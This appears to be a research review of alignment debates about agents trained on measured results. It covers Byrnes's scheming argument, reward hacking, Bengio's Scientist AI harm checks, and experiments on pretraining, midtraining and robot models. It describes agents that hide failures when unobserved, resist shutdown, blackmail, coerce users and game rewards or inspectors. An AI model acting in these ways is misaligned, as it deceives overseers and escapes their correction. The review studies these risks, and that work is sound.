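Researchers have long known about both faults and have built impressive agents anyway. Byrnes credits what he calls the usual agent debugging loop, in which researchers train an agent and see what it does. If they don't like the result, they switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. For example, an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners learned to spin in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Its programmers could reward it for passing waypoints along the course, or remove the targets it was circling. Similarly, the alloy laboratory could start measuring its samples with callipers.

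This works as long as people can see the fault and the agent doesn't obstruct the repair. Byrnes expects both conditions to fail once agents plan well enough. A good planner prepares for likely obstacles, as people do when they pack a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. A programmer who might shut the agent down is one such obstacle, so the agent might behave well in front of its programmers while it gathers money and makes copies of itself elsewhere. Until agents can plan that well, every repair yields a better product, so the company has little reason to doubt its method.

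An AI might show warning signs, such as a clumsy attempt to hide something, but Byrnes thinks developers would train the signs away and leave the motive in place. His follow-up essay, *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), explains how. If a reward depends only on outward behaviour, a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught lying.

Suppose an agent gains 1 point by hiding a failed experiment, and loses 10 if an inspector finds out. If the inspector finds out with probability p, hiding a failure is worth on average

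(1 − p) × 1 − p × 10 = 1 − 11p

and honesty is worth 0. If inspectors check half of all experiments at random, hiding loses 4.5 points each time and training makes the agent honest. But if they check 95% of daytime runs and 5% of night runs, hiding loses 9.45 points by day and gains 0.45 by night. The highest-scoring policy is then to report failures by day and hide them at night.

More night inspections or a heavier penalty would fix this example, and Byrnes doesn't deny that people can prevent a lot of misbehaviour. His claim is about what an agent would do if it were sure it could misbehave without being caught. Developers can set traps that look like safe opportunities to misbehave and penalize an agent that falls for one, but Byrnes thinks the agent would mostly learn to recognize traps. He compares it to a prisoner who has been caught escaping several times but still walks out when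 the guards are gone and the door is open. The comparison is a little unfair, because the prisoner wanted freedom before any of the punishments, whereas training shapes what an agent wants from the beginning. But it does show why good behaviour after punishment is weak evidence about motives.

The same reasoning makes Byrnes's view hard to test. He predicts that a scheming agent will behave well until it has a real opportunity, so years of good behaviour are only weak evidence against his view. In the 2026 essay he concedes that today's systems provide no direct evidence either way about the future systems he has in mind.

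### User ratings as another measurement to game

Silver and Sutton's two-level plan, in which user feedback adjusts the weights on the measured signals, should correct for the paint shaker. A user whose tracker has disappeared gives a low rating, and the weight on steps falls. But the agent then earns most of its reward from sleep, which it could increase by drugging the user. Byrnes imagines a version with 100 adjustable weights and calls the range of possible rewards a "snake pit". If a capable agent would do something terrible under every setting of the weights, a better method of choosing between settings doesn't help.

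Byrnes's claim is too pessimistic for a weak agent, since it holds only if the agent can take the tracker or drug somebody. An assistant that can only suggest exercise plans will do little damage under most settings, and feedback can steer it from exhausting runs to morning walks.

Another possibility is to make people's well-being the agent's overall goal, as Silver suggested on DeepMind's podcast, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that the system would receive only signs of well-being, such as a rating, a facial expression or a stress reading, and that a capable agent could obtain good ones by threatening people or altering their brains. He challenges Silver and Sutton to write down a reward function for well-being, and offers to show how an agent would game it.

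One commenter objected that an agent can't force anybody to do anything early in its training, so its attempts would earn bad ratings and it would learn to avoid them. Byrnes answered that AlphaZero learns early that losing its queen is bad, yet later discovers queen sacrifices that win. AlphaZero, however, could safely lose its queen in millions of practice games. An agent in a hospital can't rehearse coercion, so it would have to work out from its knowledge of people that a threat would succeed on the first try. Byrnes is therefore right only if such agents become extremely good planners.

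Byrnes also considers giving agents short-term goals. An agent that cares only about a user's fitness over the next hour would gain little from stealing money or hiding copies of itself. He agrees that this could reduce the danger, but agents with short-term goals would lose the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton see as a main attraction of learning from experience.

### Whether useful agents would force a solution

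Another commenter suggested that companies will have to solve specification gaming just to make agents useful. If a company sets a million AI agents to work on improving AI, and their training rewards papers that look good, the agents will write convincing papers about methods that don't work, and progress will stall until somebody fixes the training. On this view, nobody can build Byrnes's dangerous agent without first learning how to specify what people want.

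Byrnes thinks a reward button would get round the problem until the agent is able to seize the button. The owner asks the agent to earn a billion dollars, and presses the button only after the money has arrived, a waiting period has passed and checks have found nothing wrong. The owner doesn't need to understand the method, just as people can tell that an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how it was made. The agent would have to learn from very rare rewards, but Byrnes expects any system capable of running a company to manage that.

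He excludes alignment research because people can accept a wrong argument and never find out. The commenter was more hopeful, arguing that checking a solution is usually much easier than finding one.

Byrnes's argument is the stronger one in this exchange when applied to laboratories. A company can test an alloy by bending it, leaving it in salt water and putting it in a machine, then decide whether to reward the agent that designed it. Rewards based on such tests could make the agent very useful without anybody working out how to specify good treatment of people.

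Events since 2025 are awkward for both of them. In the same discussion, Byrnes called the dishonesty of OpenAI's model o3 a minor problem that companies would correct very soon without new ideas. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had seen reward hacking, another name for specification gaming, in recent training runs, and predicts that it will become more common. More than a year after Byrnes's prediction, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) still describes reward hacking in the leading models.

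That essay also gives a reason why repairs may not last. Some hacks are peculiar sequences of moves that exploit one Atari game. Others are a general policy of gaming whatever produces the score, and the hacks in leading models appear to be of this kind. Such a policy can earn the highest possible reward, so further training may lead a model to adopt it even after the model has learned the behaviour people wanted.

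So ordinary fixes have worked less well on visible faults than Byrnes expected. But companies have built far more capable models without solving the problem, which is evidence against the idea that they must solve it to make models useful. They might still have to solve it later, if gaming becomes expensive enough.

Silver and Sutton could accept all this and still defend step-by-step correction. One commenter suggested that somebody sympathetic to Silver might reply that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem, and that researchers will have time to work on it before any system can do irreversible harm. Byrnes replied that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until somebody finds one. Researchers will have plenty of examples to study if agents start to conceal things while they are still bad at it and can't do much damage, but far fewer if agents become skilled at concealment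 and capable of serious harm at the same time.

### What the argument assumes about the system

Byrnes has in mind an agent that makes long-range plans, acts on its own in the world, never stops learning, and gets all or almost all of its behaviour from reinforcement learning. He also assumes that its reward depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world, as any reward from a spectrometer or a step counter does. Human social drives are different in his account because they respond partly to what a person is thinking, so someone can feel guilty about a theft that nobody will ever discover. Byrnes suspects that a reward function with this property could make an AI system both capable and kind, since some clever and ambitious people are kind, but nobody yet knows how to write one.

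As of 2026, no known system fits the whole description. The small statistical model in a typical self-driving laboratory only picks the next furnace setting and cannot plan against its owners. Byrnes is happy for ruthless optimizers to play chess or design chips. GPT-5's weights didn't change when it designed protein mixtures for Ginkgo. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans a system that comes closer because it would have no pretraining, but it would start in simulation.

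It is less clear whether this view applies to language models that train on laboratory results. Byrnes thinks today's chatbots are mostly decent because they inherit their behaviour from people. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he expects them to fall short of superintelligence if their abilities continue to come mainly from imitation, and to become ruthless if developers find a way to take them far beyond human knowledge by training them to pursue results. Commenters replied that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of these models' training, and that a model which starts out imitating people might keep humanlike aims as it gets better at pursuing results.

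Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models are sealed in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years, in the hope that they will develop new sciences. The models would have to keep updating their weights with new ideas. Errors would accumulate unless something selected which ideas to keep, and Byrnes thinks that selection has to be based on which ideas achieve results. After enough centuries, what the models learned this way would outweigh what they had learned from human text, including decency.

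One commenter estimated a more than 50% chance that models would stay good if developers continued character training (training a model to act from good values) alongside the other training. The commenter noted that people often interpret new experiences through values they already hold, which can strengthen those values. Byrnes's box allows no human input, so it has little bearing on a company that trains a model on crystal yields for a month and can add as much character training as it likes. His argument becomes more relevant as the training on results gets longer and people supervise less of it.

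Researchers who work on today's models also disagree about what reinforcement learning does to good motives. In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Redwood Research plans for reward hacking to persist. It proposes giving a model a fairly harmless desire for high scores, which developers can satisfy once the model is in use. Once that desire is satisfied, the model needs good motives to act on, and Redwood is unsure whether they would survive the training.

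*we need to rl less* is more hopeful. It suggests that perhaps most models want to behave well at some point in training, then learn to cheat because their tasks are too hard. It recommends setting tasks that a model can pass in about four tries. This is often not possible in experimental science. In a typical protein campaign, a model would need about seven to ten tries for each design that binds.

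## The view that a system should explain its measurements and not pursue goals

Byrnes warns that facts alone give an AI system no reason to care about people. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, hopes to put the same point to use. If a system only learns facts, it may have no goals at all, and so no bad ones. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a system of this kind and call it Scientist AI. It would learn theories that explain its data and answer questions with probabilities. Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

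In the Scientist AI proposal, an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. Having a goal means preferring one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, but a program trained only to estimate the chance of rain accurately has no preference about the weather. Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it would act only by reporting probabilities.

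### From measurements to theories

The training data would include human text, but most of it would be relabelled as claims. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes software that sorts every record before training. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems go in as facts, and nearly everything else goes in as a claim that somebody made. "The Earth is flat" becomes "a website stated in 2025 that the Earth is flat", and the system has to estimate whether the claim is true. The system is meant to explain what people write without picking up their habits. Those habits include lying and self-preservation, but also the decency that Byrnes credits for the behaviour of today's chatbots.

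This approach gives instrument data a privileged place, which is risky. If a thermometer reads 40 degrees high, recording "the furnace was at 900 °C" adds a false fact to the data. Recording "this thermometer read 900 °C" would be safer, because it leaves the true temperature open. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) expect occasional errors like this and recommend quality checks. They say what sorting the data must achieve but give no algorithm for it.

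From the sorted data, a world model generates theories and weighs them by Bayes' rule:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−L) × P(data | theory)

Here L is the number of bits needed to state the theory, so a theory that takes 10 more bits than its rival starts out 1,024 times less likely. An inference step then computes answers to questions as a weighted average of the theories' predictions.

Suppose a laboratory wants to heat a new powder to 900 °C in a sealed crucible. Under theory A the powder is stable, while under theory B it gives off gas and has a 20% chance of bursting the crucible. B takes two more bits to state, so its prior probability is a quarter of A's, but the existing measurements are four times as probable under B. The two theories are therefore equally likely, and averaging over them gives a 10% chance of a burst. A network trained in the ordinary way might learn only theory A and predict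 no danger.

Real problems have too many possible theories to list, so a neural network would have to approximate the average over them. Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. They regard this as a safety advantage over agents, which they expect to become more dangerous with greater capability.

### Blocking what looks too harmful

Ordinary code around the predictor would block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1%, it would stop the laboratory from heating the powder. People set the limit and describe in plain language what counts as harm. If a description has several plausible readings, the code can block an action that is dangerous under only one of them. The predictor needs an accurate model of what people consider harmful, but it doesn't need a goal of preventing harm.

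An answer can also be harmful. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to serious harm, so the user gets no answer. The 2026 version of the check compares releasing an answer with withholding it:

Δ = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold), where logit p = ln( p ÷ (1 − p) )

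If the chance of harm without an answer were 1%, Δ would be −0.85 − (−4.60), or 3.75, and the code would compare that with its limit. The rule depends on silence being the safe choice, which it may not be in a hospital. Several answers or experiments could also each pass the check but be dangerous together. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge both problems and leave them to whoever designs a particular system.

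All this depends on the predictor reporting harm honestly. The main protection is a rule called consequence invariance: training uses a fixed dataset and never adjusts the predictor according to what happened after somebody used its answers. A predictor could influence an election by publishing a forecast, but it would earn nothing for having done so. Bengio and colleagues then prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

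P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can compute either number in practice, so the bound is reassuring only if there are good reasons to think both are small.

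The paper's example is a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies. The chatbot could seriously harm 100 users, over 100 risky replies each, only if the predictor misjudged all 10,000 replies. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share making all of them would be 10^(−20,000). That figure depends on the errors being independent, which the theorem doesn't assume. A predictor that underrates slow emotional harm could make all 10,000 errors for that one reason.

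### How to value an experiment

A system that learns from instruments needs somebody or something to choose the next measurement. The 2025 proposal uses expected information gain, which is the average amount by which an experiment reduces uncertainty about which theory is right. Entropy measures the uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

EIG(a) = H(before) − Σ_y P(y | a) × H(after result y)

Here a is the experiment, y a possible result, and p the probability of each theory. Two equally likely theories have an entropy of 1 bit. In the powder example, a pressure sensor on a full-size batch might point to the correct theory 90% of the time. After either reading, the probabilities are 90% and 10%, and the entropy is 0.47 bits, so the test yields about 0.53 bits of information. A speck of powder gives off so little gas that the same test is right only 60% of the time, so the entropy is still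 0.97 bits and the test yields about 0.03.

With many possible experiments, this calculation takes a lot of computation. Bengio and colleagues would train a network to estimate the gain from simulated cases. For each case, the system picks a candidate experiment, draws a theory according to its current probability, and draws a result that the theory predicts. It then scores the result by how much more probable it is under that theory than on average. In the full-size test, a correct reading scores log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or 0.85 bits, and a wrong one scores −2.32 bits. With nine correct readings for every wrong one, the average is again 0.53 bits. A second network would propose experiments, choosing informative ones more often, and people would run or simulate them.

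The full-size batch is the most informative experiment in this example, but it has a 10% chance of bursting the crucible, and the formula for information gain does not penalize that risk. The harm check would block the full batch and allow the small test. Each small test shifts the odds between the theories by a factor of 1.5, toward either A or B. The estimated risk of the full batch falls below 1% once readings for A outnumber readings for B by eight, which takes 40 small tests on average if A is true.

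Another approach would subtract an experiment's risk from the value of the information it produces. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* describes a score like this, which weighs better predictions and explanations against cost and risk. With such a score, a valuable enough result could justify a dangerous experiment. A fixed risk threshold rules that out, so it is the better choice for serious harms.

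Neither method helps with a hazard that no theory predicts. If the world model had never generated theory B, the estimated risk would have been zero. The 2026 safety case covers only hazards that can be inferred from the data, and data are scarcest for experiments at the edge of knowledge.

### Whether choosing experiments makes the system an agent

There is a good case that a program that chooses its own experiments has a goal by Bengio's own definition. When it picks the full-size batch over the speck, it prefers one result, less uncertainty, and selects actions to get it. How much this matters depends on how far ahead the program plans and which actions it is permitted to take. A program that only picks the next furnace setting poses little danger. But one that plans a year of research to gain as much information as possible has the same reasons as Byrnes's agents to gather resources and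 avoid being switched off. If its permitted actions are broad enough, it could also choose to break into a rival's private server that holds the answer, because doing so would be extremely informative.

The 2025 paper addresses the risk that a system might tamper with its sources of information. It proposes excluding such actions from the experiments under consideration and having the system reason about an imagined world that its own computations can't affect. It also proposes that people run the experiments, which is a safeguard but gives up the closed loop that makes a self-driving laboratory fast.

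LawZero has since distinguished more sharply between explaining measurements and pursuing goals. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that performs no experiments and has no desire for new knowledge. Faced with theories A and B, it would only average them. The safety case published in July 2026 allows the wider system to search, use tools and gather information, but the predictor supplies only probabilities, and separate code that people can inspect makes the decisions.

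This is a reasonable reply about the predictor, but the whole system would still be an agent if its code chose experiments and robots ran them without people. A non-agentic predictor therefore doesn't make the laboratory safe. The advantage is that the goal would be in code that people can read and change, rather than in a network's weights.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) questions why a trustworthy Scientist AI would need a second one to vet its experiments. The powder example suggests that vetting is needed because the experiment a system honestly identifies as most informative could still burst the crucible.

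Training on the results is harder to reconcile with the proposal. Bengio and colleagues allow new measurements to join a larger dataset for a later training run, but their safety argument no longer applies if the predictor learns from feedback on its own actions. The argument therefore excludes the language models that Lila and Periodic Labs intend to post-train on rewards from laboratory results. It also covers only one predictor at a time. It wouldn't cover a laboratory that retrained its predictor every month on experiments chosen with the previous one's help, because those predictors would influence each other's data.

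### Whether users would add goals anyway

Gwern Branwen argued in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that only answer questions will lose out to systems that act. Agents are more useful because nobody has to carry out their advice. They can also become more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect and what to compute. Instruments strengthen the second reason. A competitor willing to heat a full-size batch would get its answer the same day, while a cautious laboratory was still working through 40 small tests.

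Bengio and colleagues reply that the surrounding code can give a predictor most of these abilities. The predictor may, for example, consult a database or run a simulation, provided that this improves the answer to the current question and doesn't train the predictor to steer events. They also point out that much scientific work needs only a narrow system. This is persuasive for a laboratory optimizing one alloy, where a small model choosing from a fixed set of settings loses little by having no wider goals, but less so for a company that wants to automate research as a whole. The safety case leaves the design of a full agent to later work.

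The 2025 paper describes how users could add goals to Scientist AI. A program would repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, carry out the answer, and feed back what happened. To prevent this, Fornasiere and colleagues would restrict access, allow only factual questions, and forbid questions about how agents would behave. Those rules could work on a service that LawZero runs, but someone with a copy of the system could ignore them. Bengio and colleagues therefore call for laws and international treaties as well.

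Branwen's prediction about incentives has held up well, since companies such as Discovery Loop now sell autonomy as the product. LawZero is also moving toward autonomy, and its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes extending the system to agents as a current area of research. If that succeeds, it would show that an honest predictor can be part of a useful agent. Competitors would still need a reason to accept the delays caused by LawZero's harm check.

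### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has not published results from a working Scientist AI. The one experimental paper on LawZero's *Research* page tests whether existing language models, such as Llama and Qwen, can detect when someone disturbs their internal activity. The training methods proposed for the world model have worked on small, specialized problems, but as of 2025 nobody had shown that they work at anywhere near the scale of a leading AI system.

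LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and testing core components. The final predictor is supposed to start from random weights, because a pretrained language model might already have absorbed human goals. As an intermediate test, Bengio and colleagues suggest fine-tuning an existing language model on the sorted data to see whether it reasons more accurately and behaves more safely. They also suggest searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that such predictors are rare, but the search couldn't prove that claim.

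## How much a model's values depend on human text

Byrnes attributes the decency of today's chatbots to their imitation of people, while Silver and Sutton expect training on measured results and a little human feedback to be enough for good behavior. An obvious test would be to train one model on text and another of the same size on instrument readings, then compare how they treat people. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments vary how much text about AI systems a model is trained on, or give a text-trained model further training and check whether its behavior changes.

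### Changing what a model reads about AI

Web text contains many stories about machines that lie, seize power or refuse to be switched off. A model that learns to continue such text and is then told it is an AI assistant might predict that an AI assistant does the same. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call this self-fulfilling misalignment. They trained a set of models from scratch to test it.

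Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 to train. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly longer or better-quality text in a stage called midtraining. The models differed in what their training text said about AI. One was trained on the ordinary mix. For another, a blocklist removed documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent machines negatively, about 9% of the web text. Two more were trained on the ordinary mix plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chose well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

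Tice and colleagues then asked the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it follow the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The bad option always offers some benefit, such as survival or extra resources. A model's misalignment score is the share of questions on which it picks the bad option, averaged over several wordings and both orders of the options. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the rest from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the situations in the first group, so the textbook questions tested whether the documents' effect extended to other situations.

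| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mix | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Ordinary mix without most writing about AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI, throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI, throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI, only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
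| Extra documents about well-behaved AI, only at the end | 1% | 1% | 9% |

Every model received the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Both sets included safety examples. The scores in the last column come from tests in which the model was also told to be helpful, honest and harmless.

Adding good examples lowered the score from 45% to 9%, a much bigger change than removing most of the writing about AI produced. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned very little about such dilemmas, whereas the good documents often showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. Some of the ordinary model's 45% may reflect confusion, because it favoured one answer position more than the other models did. Every question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first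 option would score 50%. Confusion can't explain scores as far from 50% as 9% or 74%.

After post-training, the model trained on the bad documents throughout had a lower (better) score than the ordinary model, perhaps because it had learned enough about bad behaviour for post-training to target it. But a model trained on such documents only at the end scored worse than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference.

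AI models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, wrote the text with the largest effect, the 15 million synthetic documents. People still decided what counted as good behaviour, so this is a form of human curation, but it doesn't depend on a supply of human writing. A company that trains models on crystal yields could generate such documents too.

It also took little text. The models in the last two rows of the table were trained on about half a billion tokens of synthetic documents, roughly a thousandth of their training data. After post-training, the one given good examples did as well as the model given ten times as many synthetic tokens, spread throughout training. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) argues that training should commit to values from the first token, and this result is evidence against that. Geodesic, the research group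 that ran the experiment, has since moved from full pretraining runs to midtraining larger models.

The share of human text in a system's training data therefore doesn't predict its values well, since a small amount of targeted text can affect them more than a large amount of other text. But the documents had this effect only because the models had already learned language from hundreds of billions of tokens.

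Even the filtered model was trained on more than 90% of the original web text, including any advice, arguments and apologies in it. The experiment therefore shows how writing about AI affects a model's answers, but it doesn't test whether ordinary writing about people makes a model decent, the part of Byrnes's account that matters most for instrument data.

### How far the effect spreads

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a more capable model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three on worked examples and with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding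 and reasoning questions with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden the effect of the documents.

On the original two-option questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order. The gaps between them were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found, and all three scored much better than the smaller models had.

The pattern did not hold in more realistic conversations. These tests checked, for example, whether a model followed OpenAI's published rules, deceived users, or blackmailed someone who planned to replace it. The copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones did about equally well on all but two of the tests. Good examples helped more on the blackmail test, while bad examples helped more on a test of concern for people's long-term well-being. Both copies did at least as well as the one trained on neither. OpenAI suggests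 that training on text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the examples are good or bad.

OpenAI also tested the copies as agents, for example by giving them coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. On average, the three copies did not differ significantly.

The simplest explanation is that the documents mainly taught the models how to answer one kind of question. OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that the documents might work better earlier in training. But some of Tice and colleagues' own results suggest a narrow effect. Adding stories, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, did far less than adding documents that matched the test situations. The good documents also made little difference to broad personality traits such as openness and agreeableness. OLMo 2, an open model of similar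 size that had not been trained on the synthetic documents, scored 8% on the article questions with the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, so other training can evidently produce a score that low too.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, had more success with a different kind of document: discussions of a model spec, which is a written account of how a model should behave. They trained models on these discussions and then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which spec the discussions covered. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour by agents.

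Li and colleagues used documents that discussed rules, whereas OpenAI used stories about AI systems. Li and colleagues also went on to train their models in good conduct, a step OpenAI deliberately left out. Either difference could explain the better result. If the second does, the text works partly by changing what a model learns from later conduct training. A model that went straight from such text to training on laboratory rewards would not get that conduct training.

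### Whether later training wears values away

For companies that train language models on laboratory results, what matters is whether the values learned earlier from text and ratings last.

Tice and colleagues tested this by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of harmless multiple-choice questions and Python programming. The models' misalignment scores stayed about where post-training had left them. An early draft of the paper had reported that some models drifted back towards their earlier tendencies in a smaller test, but the larger test did not confirm this.

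This is mildly reassuring for a laboratory that wants to train a model on its results, because a lot of unrelated training does not necessarily undo what a model learned about how an AI should act. But the extra training material was still text, and the models learned by copying answers rather than by searching for whatever scored highest. They had also seen the multiple-choice questions before.

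Other researchers have found that training on harmless data does weaken safety. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that two older models, LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B, became more likely to comply with harmful requests whether they trained on school mathematics, sentiment classification or code. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reviews similar findings, including one that examples with lists or mathematical formats tend to weaken safety the most. This is a concern for training on scientific data, much of which has these formats.

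The results may conflict because the studies measured different things. Tice and colleagues asked what an AI should do when it faces a dilemma itself, while the other tests checked whether a model refused a user's harmful request. A model might lose a habit of refusing more easily than a general idea of how an AI behaves. The models and training methods also differed, so this is only a guess.

Reinforcement learning seems to do less damage than copying examples. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, explain why with a model of training that maximizes

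E[reward] − β × KL(new model ‖ old model)

The KL term measures how far the new model's answers have moved from the old model's, and β sets the penalty for moving. Suppose the old model takes approach r to a problem with probability old p(r), and that approach earns an average reward g(r). At the optimum, the new probability is

new p(r) = old p(r) × exp( g(r) ÷ β ) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore favours approaches that earn more. If an approach's reward is statistically independent of its safety, the average level of safety doesn't change.

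Suppose a model proposes careful recipes 80% of the time and careless ones, which skip a venting step, 20% of the time. If both get an average reward of 0.6, the split stays at 80 to 20. If venting loses some of the product, careful recipes might average 0.4 and careless ones 0.9. The share of careful recipes would then fall to 60% with β at 0.5, and to 3% with β at 0.1.

Whether a model answers a mathematics problem correctly has little to do with whether it would help someone make a weapon, so it is reasonable to assume the two are independent. That assumption is less reasonable in a laboratory, where a shortcut can increase both yield and risk.

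Cho and colleagues used five sets of harmful prompts to test models before and after training on mathematics or code. On average, reinforcement learning lowered the share of harmful answers by 3 percentage points, while training on worked examples raised it by 25.

Individual models varied around this average. On the largest set, of 1,000 prompts, two of the six models trained by reinforcement learning improved a great deal, but both started from a model that gave harmful answers 63% of the time. In the other four, the rate of harmful answers rose by 1 to 6 percentage points. The largest rise, from 10% to 16%, was in a 32-billion-parameter model. The rate rose much further, to 28% and 50%, in two models that had the same starting point but learned from worked examples.

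The KL penalty probably contributed little to Cho and colleagues' result, because they set β at 0.001 or less in their own training. The result depends more on the tasks having little to do with harm, and perhaps on stopping training early.

OpenAI's experiment also gives reason for cautious optimism. During reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning, the three copies of the model improved on every conversation test except blackmail, even without safety training. But neither experiment used rewards from laboratory results, and no published study appears to have trained a model on physical results and then checked its values.

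A model's state before reinforcement learning may affect what it learns. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) illustrates this with "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which the more often a model already tries an approach, the more chances that approach has to earn reward and become stronger. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 60% of the time, cheats 10% of the time and fails otherwise, and that honesty and cheating earn the same reward. Under a simple version of the training rule, the first update strengthens honesty six times as much as cheating. Good habits learned from text could therefore last when honesty earns as much reward as cheating, but they offer less protection when cheating earns more.

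Developers can also add values during reinforcement learning, so a model's values need not all come from pretraining. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for beneficial traits in realistic situations. The improvements extended beyond the subjects used in training and held up when testers put the models under pressure. A laboratory could mix such training with its own rewards.

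This assumes that the later training is harmless. Tice and colleagues also trained their models on subtly bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice. Every model became misaligned on unrelated subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. The models that had read good examples had no consistent advantage. Laboratory data contains no bad advice, but training a model with a reward it can earn by cheating might have a similar effect.

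### What robot training does to a text-trained model

Robot models are the closest thing to a test of how training on physical data affects a model's values. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) studies two families of these models. In both, developers started with a language model, extended it to handle images, and then trained it to control a robot.

At each stage, Karne and Balaji tested whether a simple classifier, called a probe, could use the model's internal activity to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. Each instruction given to the model included a harmful or harmless reason, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl to make a dog sick. The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful instruction above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

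Before robot training, the probes were almost perfect. Afterwards, their scores fell by 0.27 in one family and 0.20 in the other when an instruction only implied the harm, and by 0.14 and 0.03 when it stated the harm bluntly. The second family had continued to train on web data alongside robot data, which may have helped it keep the blunt signals but didn't protect the subtler ones.

This is the best available evidence that physical training can weaken something a model learned from text, but it is limited. The models may still contain the information in a form that a simple probe can't read. A classifier given only the words of the instructions scored at least 0.97, so the earlier probes may have detected vocabulary more than an understanding of harm. The test also used only five tasks in one simulated kitchen, and both robot models had trained specifically for tasks of that kind.

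### Whether knowing human concepts makes a system care

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that training on human text does little for alignment. On the website of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider whether training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They accept that a model learns facts about love and kindness because those facts help it predict text. But they think its behaviour comes from complicated internal machinery, and that a drive that only loosely resembles kindness would not protect people once the system became far more capable than they are.

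The advantage of human data has been compared to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet*, and correcting their typos. These changes make success astronomically more likely, but the task is still hopeless. The comparison shows that a large improvement in the odds may not be enough, but it doesn't show that alignment is nearly as hard as typing *Hamlet* by chance. Training repeatedly selects for behaviour that people want, whereas the monkeys don't learn from their mistakes.

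The experiments on text do not refute Yudkowsky and Soares. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how a model predicts that an AI assistant will behave, and a model could predict this accurately without caring about anyone. The effect faded in OpenAI's more realistic tests, which also fits the sceptical view. The results of Li and colleagues and of Jagadeesh and colleagues fit it less well, because in both cases values spread well beyond the training examples. None of these models was close to the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind.

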